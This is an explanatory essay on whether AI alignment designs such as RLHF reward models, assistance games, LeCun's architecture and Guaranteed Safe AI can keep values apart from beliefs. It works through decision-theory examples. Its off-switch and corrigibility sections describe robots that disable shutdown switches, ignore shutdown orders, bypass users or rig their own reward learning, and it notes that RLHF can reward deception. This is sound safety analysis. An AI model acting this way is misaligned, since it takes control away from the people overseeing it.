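# Can alignment designs keep what a system values apart from what it believes?

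## What values and beliefs are, and three ways they can be separate

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial systems pursue what people want from them. Many designs divide a system into a part that represents what is good and a part that represents what is true or likely. In a simple chess program, for example, one rule counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and a separate procedure works out which positions follow from which moves. Programmers can improve the procedure without changing the rule. It is less clear whether systems that learn their goals from people, as language models partly do, can be divided in a similar way, and the answer depends a good deal on what "separate" means.

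Here, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, whether a person or a program. Its values are the things it wants for their own sake, regardless of what it believes the facts are. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true or likely, including what it expects its actions to cause. Much of what people say they want combines values and beliefs. A patient who asks for an antibiotic usually wants to get well and believes that the antibiotic will help.

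### How a choice combines values and beliefs

The thought that a sensible choice needs both is old. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, which told readers to consider "not only the good and evil in itself, but also the probability" of each. The modern form is expected utility theory. Its central formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, is

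EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an act and the sum runs over its possible outcomes o. P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and the utility U(o) measures how good that outcome is. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest sum. Decision theorists often interpret P as the agent's degree of belief and U as a measure of its preferences, though the mathematics doesn't require either interpretation. Under these interpretations, P represents the agent's beliefs and U represents its values.

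Suppose a user asks an AI system how to treat a cold, and the system drafts two answers, one recommending an antibiotic and the other recommending rest. A rater, meaning a person who compares or scores a system's outputs to produce training data, has to pick the better one. The rater values recovery within a week at 10, the side effects of the antibiotic at −2 and a longer illness at 0. Side effects, let us assume, are certain. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics do nothing against viruses, so the chance of recovery within a week is 0.5 either way. But the rater wrongly believes that the antibiotic raises it to 0.9. The rater's scores are then:

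- antibiotic: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7
- rest: 0.5 × 10 = 5

So the rater prefers the answer that recommends the antibiotic. With the true probabilities, the antibiotic scores 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 and rest scores 5, so the rater would prefer the answer that recommends rest. The rater's values are the same in both calculations.

Another rater might know the medical facts but like taking medicine. If taking it is worth m in itself, the antibiotic scores 3 + m, which is more than 5 when m is more than 2. At m = 4, this rater's scores are identical to the mistaken rater's.

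| Rater | Believed chance of recovery with the antibiotic | Worth of taking medicine in itself | Score for antibiotic | Score for rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 0.9 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| The same person, corrected | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Well informed, likes medicine | 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

A developer who has only the label "antibiotic preferred" cannot tell whether it came from the mistaken rater or the medicine-lover. The two call for different treatment, because a leaflet would change the mind of the mistaken rater but not that of the medicine-lover, who has made no error. A group of proofs about what choices reveal address how far this generalises.

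The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, two sets of utilities rank the possible outcomes identically, but taking the umbrella is the better choice under one set and leaving it is better under the other. Similarly, in the cold example, if recovery were worth 4 instead of 10, the mistaken rater would score the antibiotic at 1.6 and rest at 2, and would choose rest despite the false belief. We therefore can't infer a person's belief from a choice without knowing how strongly they care about the outcomes, or infer how strongly they care without knowing the belief.

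Expected utility theory describes how people ought to choose, and it often predicts their actual choices badly. Some also criticize it as an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Not all the theory's defenders measure P and U independently. In Richard Jeffrey's version, according to the encyclopedia, the permissible ways of rescaling the numbers change probability and utility together. The formula's separate symbols for probability and utility are therefore weak evidence that an agent's beliefs and values are separate.

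The philosophical split between values and beliefs goes back to David Hume. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online), he complained that moral writers move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how an "ought" could follow from an "is". If he was right, medical facts alone can't settle how much a week of illness matters. He also separated reason from desire in his account of action. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argued that reason discovers causes and effects but supplies no impulse of its own. The impulse comes from a passion, and people stop wanting to do something when they learn it won't bring about what they desire. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that action requires only a desire and a belief about means, and that reasoning can change a desire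 only if some desire is among its premises. On this view, motivation grows with the strength of the desire and the subjective probability of satisfying it, much as in the formula above. Opponents such as Stephen Darwall reply that people sometimes reason their way to a new motive without a prior desire. Others, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* records, defend "besires", states that are supposed to represent the world as beliefs do and motivate the agent as desires do. Sinhababu defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human psychology and thinks other possible agents could violate it, so it might not hold for machines.

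### The same quantities in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action and represents what someone wants. The rater's reward function gives 10 to recovery within a week and −2 to side effects. A world model is the part of a system that predicts what happens, including the results of each action. The rater's world model contains the 0.9 and the 0.5.

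A value function gives the total future reward that an agent expects from a state:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Despite its name, a value function mixes values with beliefs, because the E stands for an expectation, and computing an expectation requires probabilities for what comes next. With γ set to 1, the mistaken rater's value function assigns 7 to the state of having just taken the antibiotic, with side effects still to come, and 5 to the state of resting without it. Correcting the medical belief lowers the 7 to 3 but leaves the reward function's 10 and −2 unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) warns that papers in the field use "value" both for numerical estimates like these and for moral or ethical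 principles, without always saying which they mean.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who may nearly always prefer lines of play that capture the opponent's queen, even though the player's sole goal may be to win. In that case, capturing the queen matters to the player only because they believe it leads to winning. A value function rates the capture highly even though the reward function assigns it no reward.

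The expectation also depends on what the agent will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car: a short road along a cliff edge and a longer one well away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly but could be fatal if it doesn't. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives may prefer the short road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge. Raters of medical advice make a similar assumption when they expect the patient to finish the course of tablets.

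### From a rater's label to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use such labels. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two outputs raters chose, and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output raters would choose. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one stage in a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

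To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

With scores of 7 and 5, the mistaken rater picks the antibiotic answer about 88% of the time. If the rater used the true chances, the scores would be 3 and 5, and the rater would pick it about 12% of the time. Scores of 2 and 0, or of 107 and 105, also give 88%, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The well-informed rater with m = 4 picks the antibiotic answer at the same 88% rate, so asking both raters this question a thousand times would not distinguish them.

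Developers typically build the reward model from a language model, adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair of answers in the data, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the rater chose the antibiotic answer, the penalty is about 0.13 for a model that gave it 88% and about 2.13 for one that gave it 12%. Training lowers the average penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

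Nothing in this procedure requires the 10, the −2 or the 0.9. The network takes in a question and an answer and outputs one score. If it fits the mistaken rater's choices, it scores the antibiotic answer two points above the other. That gap is the difference between 7 and 5, which already includes the effect of the false belief. A reward model of this sort is therefore closer to the rater's expected utility than to the rater's reward function, despite its name. There is some experimental support for this outside language. Marklund and Van Roy point to 2017 results from Christiano and colleagues, in which reward functions learned from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour gave credit for reward that the people expected to come later.

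Preference data have other limits that are easy to confuse with this one. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Reward models also reproduce human choices imperfectly. Lambert and colleagues put their agreement with people at roughly 60 to 75% in the literature up to 2023. Some labels may express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up a response from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, part of the data contains neither a value nor a belief worth recovering. The antibiotic case is a different problem, because the label misleads even though the rater is sincere, consistent and attentive.

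### Separate parts, separate recovery, independent change

People want to keep values apart from beliefs for three reasons. They want a system to learn more about the world without its goals changing. They want to inspect or correct those goals without auditing everything the system takes to be true. And they want the system to learn from people whose beliefs are wrong, which matters because, as Marklund and Van Roy observe, one reason for building AI systems is to help with decisions that people make badly. These aims require different kinds of separation.

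Values and beliefs can be **separate parts** of a design, as in a program that keeps a table of rewards in one place and a world model in another. One can usually check this by reading the design. The separation makes inspection possible in principle, but it doesn't ensure that the values component contains only values or that the beliefs component contains only beliefs.

**Separate recovery.** Someone who has the data can work out the values and the beliefs individually. A quantity is called identifiable if the data, given the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The single antibiotic label doesn't make the rater's values and beliefs identifiable, since a believed recovery chance of 0.9 with no taste for medicine fits the label as well as a chance of 0.5 with a taste worth 4. Further data might help, such as the rater's own estimate of how likely recovery is, or a choice between the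 antibiotic and a sugar pill. Adding assumptions can also single out one answer, but it may be the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person watching a robot look for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving at the left edge reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a move to the left. A learning system that knows the true layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

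**Independent change.** Either values or beliefs can change without changing the other. If the mistaken rater learns the truth about antibiotics, the 0.9 should fall to 0.5 while the 10 and the −2 stay the same. The rater's choice should change too, because the rater wanted the antibiotic only as a way to recover, and Hume would expect that wish to disappear along with the belief behind it. So a system that gives new advice after learning a new fact has not necessarily changed its values, and a test of independent change has to examine what the system wants for its own sake. A change in values should also leave beliefs the same, which would not be the case if a growing fondness for medicine led the well-informed rater to believe that antibiotics cure colds.

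A design can keep values and beliefs separate in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose developers build a system with a reward table and an accurate world model, train it on the mistaken rater's label, and assume that raters' medical beliefs are correct. The world model puts the chance of recovery at 0.5 with or without medicine, so the system can account for the label only by entering a reward of more than 2 for taking medicine. The table and the world model are separate parts, and the developers can train the world model on any amount of clinical trial evidence without changing the table. But the table now holds the rater's mistake about antibiotics as a value, so medical evidence can't correct it, and the system keeps recommending antibiotics for colds.

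## How alignment designs divide values from beliefs

The designs researchers have proposed for real systems divide values from beliefs in different places, and in each design something has to pass between the two before the system can do anything useful.

### Reward models

In RLHF, the division is between two networks. The reward model scores answers, and the language model trained against it has the knowledge needed to write them. Developers can train the same language model against a reward model built from other people's labels and get a system that behaves differently. Supporters like this flexibility. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Jan Leike and co-authors call the method "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", so long as people supply enough feedback. The method is also attractive in practice because raters can often recognise a good answer when nobody can write down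 a rule for one.

But the reward model needs knowledge too. It starts out as a language model, so it comes to the raters' labels with a large stock of beliefs about medicine, law and whatever else its training text covered. Suppose the labels favour accurate medical advice. When a question concerns a drug that no rater ever saw, the network can only judge accuracy by what it has absorbed about that drug. Two developers who use the same labels but start from different language models may therefore get different scores, although the raters' values are the same in both cases. (Which factual errors reward models really make is something researchers can test directly.)

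Lambert and colleagues trace part of the problem to control theory, from which RLHF borrowed its optimisation techniques. Engineers in that field might minimise a machine's energy use, which they can measure without asking anyone's opinion. Human preferences, however, drift over time, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them at all. Lambert and colleagues therefore treat a reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate picture of human values.

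The division also mostly disappears once training ends, because developers usually release only the language model. Its weights hold both the medical knowledge and whatever values the training instilled, so auditors have no separate component where they can inspect the values. To change those values, developers have to retrain the same weights that store the knowledge.

### Assistance games

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also argues that RLHF rewards deception, because raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, and that it gives a system no reason to stay uncertain about what its user wants. The paper favors assistance games, in which a system serves a person's reward function without knowing what that function is. The system's success depends on the person's true reward, so it gains nothing by winning approval through deceit.

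Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea its standard form. One of them, Stuart Russell, is its best-known advocate. They began from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the inferred reward function as its own would want coffee, when it ought to want the person to have some. Their game consists of

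⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states. A^H and A^R are the actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and γ is the discount factor. The starting state and the true parameter θ are drawn from the distribution P₀. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), but only the human sees θ.

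T is the robot's world model, and at first sight R is its value part. Yet R is incomplete without θ, and all the robot has on θ is a probability distribution b, which it updates whenever the human acts:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × π^H(a^H | s, θ)

Here π^H, the robot's model of the person, gives the probability that someone with parameter θ would do what this person has just done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can play optimally using only the current state, the robot's belief b and the human's own knowledge of θ. So for the robot, whether the person likes coffee or tea is a question of fact about the person. The design's value side keeps only a general instruction to serve θ and the formula that turns θ into reward, while the specific content of the person's values becomes part of the robot's beliefs. This is useful because evidence can correct a belief, but a robot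 with a bad model of people will get their values wrong.

An office-supplies example from the same paper shows how much the outcome depends on that model. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them. Suppose the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone and initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It concludes from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person would do better to make one paperclip and one staple. That pair is worth only 0.02 less than two staples, and a robot that expects to be taught would infer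 from it that the person values the two items about equally.

For years researchers tried assistance games only on toy problems with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their system, a network predicts rewards and human actions, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated partner, the assistant placed about 27% of the goal structure and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. These results are good evidence that a machine can infer a person's goal from a very large number of possibilities. They are weaker evidence that it can do so when the person is mistaken, since the player can see the target house and has little to be wrong about.

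*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to language-model assistants that must decide whether to ask a question or proceed with the task. On a household-planning benchmark with simulated users, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The method keeps all the formal parts of the framework but uses language models for most of them. The models propose what the user might want, weigh the proposals, simulate the user's reply and score the outcome. If such a model had the false belief that antibiotics cure colds, the error could enter at each of these steps.

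### The off-switch game

Much of the interest in assistance games comes from a result about shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Let U be the action's worth to the person, with 0 for switching off. Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 6 and a 30% chance that it is −10:

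| Robot's move | Expected worth to the person |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 |
| Wait for a person who errs one time in ten | 0.9 × 4.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.48 |

Waiting is best because the person will block the action exactly when it would do harm. With these numbers, it remains best until the person errs about 42% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that U is 6, acting at once is worth 5.84, and waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 1.7% of the time. A completely certain robot should wait only if the person never errs.

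Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as if lightning had struck it. Their example of a case for ignoring the switch is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They also warn against making robots more uncertain than the evidence warrants, since such robots do less good.

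*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with imperfect people, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

But U is the worth of an action, so it depends on facts as well as values. In the example of the cold, ordering an antibiotic is actually worth 2 less than resting, though the mistaken rater believes it is worth 2 more and would approve the order. The basic off-switch game leaves out such cases by assuming that the person decides according to the true value of U.

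Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine does. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

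| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. Both players know the payoffs and the user is perfectly rational, so the assistant bypasses the user because the two know different facts, not because of any doubt about values. Giving the user more information doesn't reliably help, since Garber and colleagues found cases where it makes the assistant defer less.

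### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot can doubt only what its designers left open. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. When θ is 1, the risky action makes the person lose 50, but the faulty robot expects to gain 54. The person orders it to shut down. The robot may correctly infer from the order that θ is 1, but it carries on because its formula gives the risky action the highest value when θ is 1. This happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the gains from all the other games can offset.

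The robot's belief about θ can be perfectly accurate. The error is in the formula that connects θ to reward, which the design assumes is correct. Carey concludes that this kind of deference would require a machine that is uncertain about everything that could matter, which he considers computationally hopeless. He prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. In his example, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order lets the person earn 0.9 per game. The gain vanishes if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, so the robot must also have no reason to avoid or remove the module.

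According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether treating shutdown as evidence is a strength or a flaw in these robots. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argues that it is a strength in the long run, because a robot with a perfect model can do better than one that obeys blindly. The paper concedes that a robot obeys too little if its model omits something the person cares about. Superfluous features make it obey more, so the paper recommends including too many features rather than too few. It also proposes a trial period in which the robot follows orders and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the robot defers from then on.

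Carey answers with a robot whose world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot sees the person choose that action every time, passes the test with a perfect score, and then always performs the bad version. I find this the more telling of his examples on whether values can be kept apart from beliefs, since a test meant to catch errors about values fails because of an error about the world.

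*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces a single reward function with several in strict order of priority, putting safety ahead of the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper proves that no single numerical reward can guarantee five standard requirements for corrigibility in every setting of a certain kind, including settings where the agent can modify its own reward function. Ranking the reward functions separates some values from others, but the agent still has to predict whether a given action would be catastrophic.

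Even a robot with the right formula and the right world model can be impossible to correct if it misreads people. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block on the side, while the other shape allows a block on the side or on top. If the robot assumes people ignore it, it will think the person is at most twice as likely to put a block on the side when they want the right shape as when they want the other. If it began 25% confident in the right shape, its confidence rises to 40% at most, and it builds the wrong one. If it starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it from building that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that interprets actions as deliberate signals. It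 would conclude from a block on the side that the person wants the shape that requires it, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. Other researchers worry that this fails with people who aren't signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it gives people more control over the outcome whether or not they are signalling.

People may also be unsure of their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options paid off. An assistant sometimes did worse than no assistant when it assumed that these people already knew the best option and only occasionally chose wrongly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) does not infer preferences. Its assistant instead increases the person's ability to affect what happens, so it needs beliefs about what people can do but not about what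 they want.

### Values that the learner can influence

A machine that learns its values from people may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

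They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which requires that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here h is the agent's history, μ ranges over the possible environments, and P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ. The agent can learn which environment it is in by acting, but its actions can't change which reward function goes with that environment, so learning values amounts to learning facts.

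Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent with the riggable process never asked either of them. It kept its even split between the two reward functions and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. Judged by the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent coin flips, the agent with the riggable process asked the father because he stood nearer, although the experimenters had defined the mother's answer as correct.

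To prevent rigging, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right reward function by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write it itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on. However, people have to get the procedure right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, which is hard to reconcile with the wish to keep machines correctable.

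Assistance games meet the stricter condition in the formal model, because nature draws θ before anyone moves, but real preferences may respond to the assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let preferences vary from round to round and give efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best achievable reward. Their guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. They also prove basic limits on what the assistant can learn if an adversary can choose each preference based on earlier rounds.

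### Values written over a world model

In another family of designs, people write the value part and machines learn the rest. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed one in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes his system as combining a world model with a cost module, which computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. The cost module consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which covers such things as damage to the agent or breaches of behavioural rules, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost.

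The design therefore firmly separates the intrinsic cost from the system's beliefs. The critic belongs with the beliefs, because it predicts cost much as a value function predicts reward, and new facts should change it. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) also assigns the influence of culture, norms and other people to the critic. On that account, much of what people ordinarily call an agent's values would be in a component that makes predictions.

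LeCun has described the architecture as "controllable and steerable". The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this depends on what goes into the intrinsic cost, and that nobody yet knows how to write one that produces kindness. Unlike wasted energy, a user's wellbeing is not easy to measure, and a fixed formula for it would have to refer to whatever the world model has learned to represent, which may change.

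LeCun left Meta in late 2025. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the funding of his company, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion. In September 2026, the company said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Even if world models succeed, someone would still have to write the intrinsic cost.

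Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three parts: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier checks that a proposed plan meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a proof that the probability of meeting it is above some threshold. Supporters point out that people can inspect the specification and check the proof without trusting the system that proposed the plan. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the specification requires at least a 0.8 chance of recovery within a week, and the world model uses the mistaken rater's figure of 0.9 for an antibiotic, the plan to take it passes with a valid proof. With the true figure of 0.5, the same plan fails. The design keeps the medical mistake out of the specification, where the values are, but the patient still gets a plan based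 on that mistake.

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" goes further and tries to leave goals out of the system. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference engine that answers questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it. If asked about the cold, the system should answer that the chance of recovery is 0.5 with or without the antibiotic, and leave a person to decide what recovery is worth. It could also guard another AI by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the probability is too high. People would have to choose the threshold and define harm. If they define harm as whatever people would object to, the system needs beliefs about people's values, much as the robot in an assistance game does. The proposal also relies on the hope that training for accurate prediction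 won't produce goals as a by-product.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) offers some support for designing world models deliberately. It describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients. An observer who knows what the AI is trying to maximise and sees all its results still can't tell which treatment it would favour for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two world models fit those results but lead to opposite choices, so knowing a system's values is not enough to predict what it will do.

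### Designs without the split

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, describes wants and predictions in the same terms. An agent has a probability distribution P*(o) over the observations it prefers, and it chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

G = −E[ln P*(o)] − E[information gain]

The first term penalises policies likely to lead to observations with low preferred probability, and the second favours policies the agent would learn something from. Setting P*(o) proportional to e^U(o) converts utilities into preferred probabilities. If recovery has utility 10 and a longer illness has utility 0, the preferred probability of recovery is about 0.99995. The agent then in some sense "expects" to recover, even though it predicts recovery with probability 0.5.

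So the theory has no separate quantity for values, though programmers commonly store P* in its own array and can edit it there. The distinction is harder to maintain in versions where the agent learns P* from what it usually observes, because a belief about what is common then becomes a preference for it.

By contrast, a written constitution starts with values in a readable document, but training mixes them with everything else the model learns. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and a model's judgements then replace many of the comparisons made by human raters. Anyone can read the principles, and developers can edit them without editing any factual claims. After training, however, the same weights encode both the principles and the facts. The model also needs its beliefs to apply the principles. If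 a principle says to avoid harming users, a model that believes antibiotics cure colds may still recommend them while following that principle.

| Design | Value part | Belief part | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Score for each answer | Language model, and the reward model itself | Raters' choices track what is good |
| Assistance game | Instruction to serve θ, and the reward formula | World model, belief about θ, model of the person | The formula and the model of the person are right |
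| LeCun's architecture | Intrinsic cost | World model and critic | Someone can write a suitable intrinsic cost |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Specification | World model | The world model is accurate where safety depends on it |
| Scientist AI | People's questions and thresholds, outside the system | The whole system | Training for prediction produces no goals |
| Active inference | Preferred distribution over observations | Predictive model | Probabilities can express what the agent wants |
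| Written constitution | The text, before training | The model's weights, which also absorb the text | The model learns what the text means |

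## Proofs that choices alone do not reveal values and beliefs separately

Reward models and assistance games learn what people want mainly from what they choose. One choice can fit two different combinations of values and beliefs, as the antibiotic label did. Economists and computer scientists have proved that in several important settings, more than one combination would still fit even if an observer knew every choice the person would ever make.

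### Bets and the worth of winning

Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry probably thinks rain is more likely than not. Bruno de Finetti and other early decision theorists hoped to measure beliefs from such choices, and in 1954 Leonard Savage seemed to have shown how. In Savage's framework, a person doesn't know the *state* of the world and chooses between *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome in each state. Savage proved that if the person's choices obey certain consistency axioms, they maximise expected utility for some probabilities p and utilities u, and that only one p fits the choices.

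But p is unique only if an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state. Without that assumption, take any other probabilities q that, like p, give every state some chance. Then

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The right-hand side just multiplies and divides by q(s). So a person with beliefs q, whose utilities in each state are p(s)/q(s) times as large, gives every act the same score as a person with beliefs p and utilities u. The two always choose alike. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. As Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, puts it, only the products of probability and utility scale matter to decisions in the standard models.

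Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through the problem with a case that Robert Aumann once put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he is a surgeon and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. Here are two men he might be:

| Mr Smith | Chance of success | Worth of a dollar if it succeeds | Chance of failure | Worth of a dollar if it fails |
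|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the odds are even | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Confident of success | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The confident man would need money much more as a widower. He values a bet that pays $10 on success at 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 = 5, and one that pays $10 on failure at 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5. The other man also values each bet at 5. The two men value every other bet on the operation equally too, because the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar in that outcome is the same for both.

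New evidence may not tell the two men apart, even though it should change their beliefs and leave their values alone. Suppose a scan gives a result that both men consider twice as likely if the operation will succeed as if it will fail. One man's estimate of success rises from 50% to 67% and the other's from 80% to 89%. Both now value a bet on success at exactly twice a bet on failure, so they still choose alike.

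Sometimes a person's choices do show that Savage's method would misread their beliefs. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on an event that he thinks has a 10% chance, and in which she lives, than on her death, which he thinks has a 50% chance. If the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death. This breaks one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist knows not to trust the method. In another variation, he would enjoy money half as much without her. He thinks the odds are even and breaks no axiom, but the method gives success a probability of two thirds. If he would be too devastated to care about money, the method gives her death a probability of zero. Bets that look consistent could therefore leave Mrs Smith badly misinformed when she goes into the operation.

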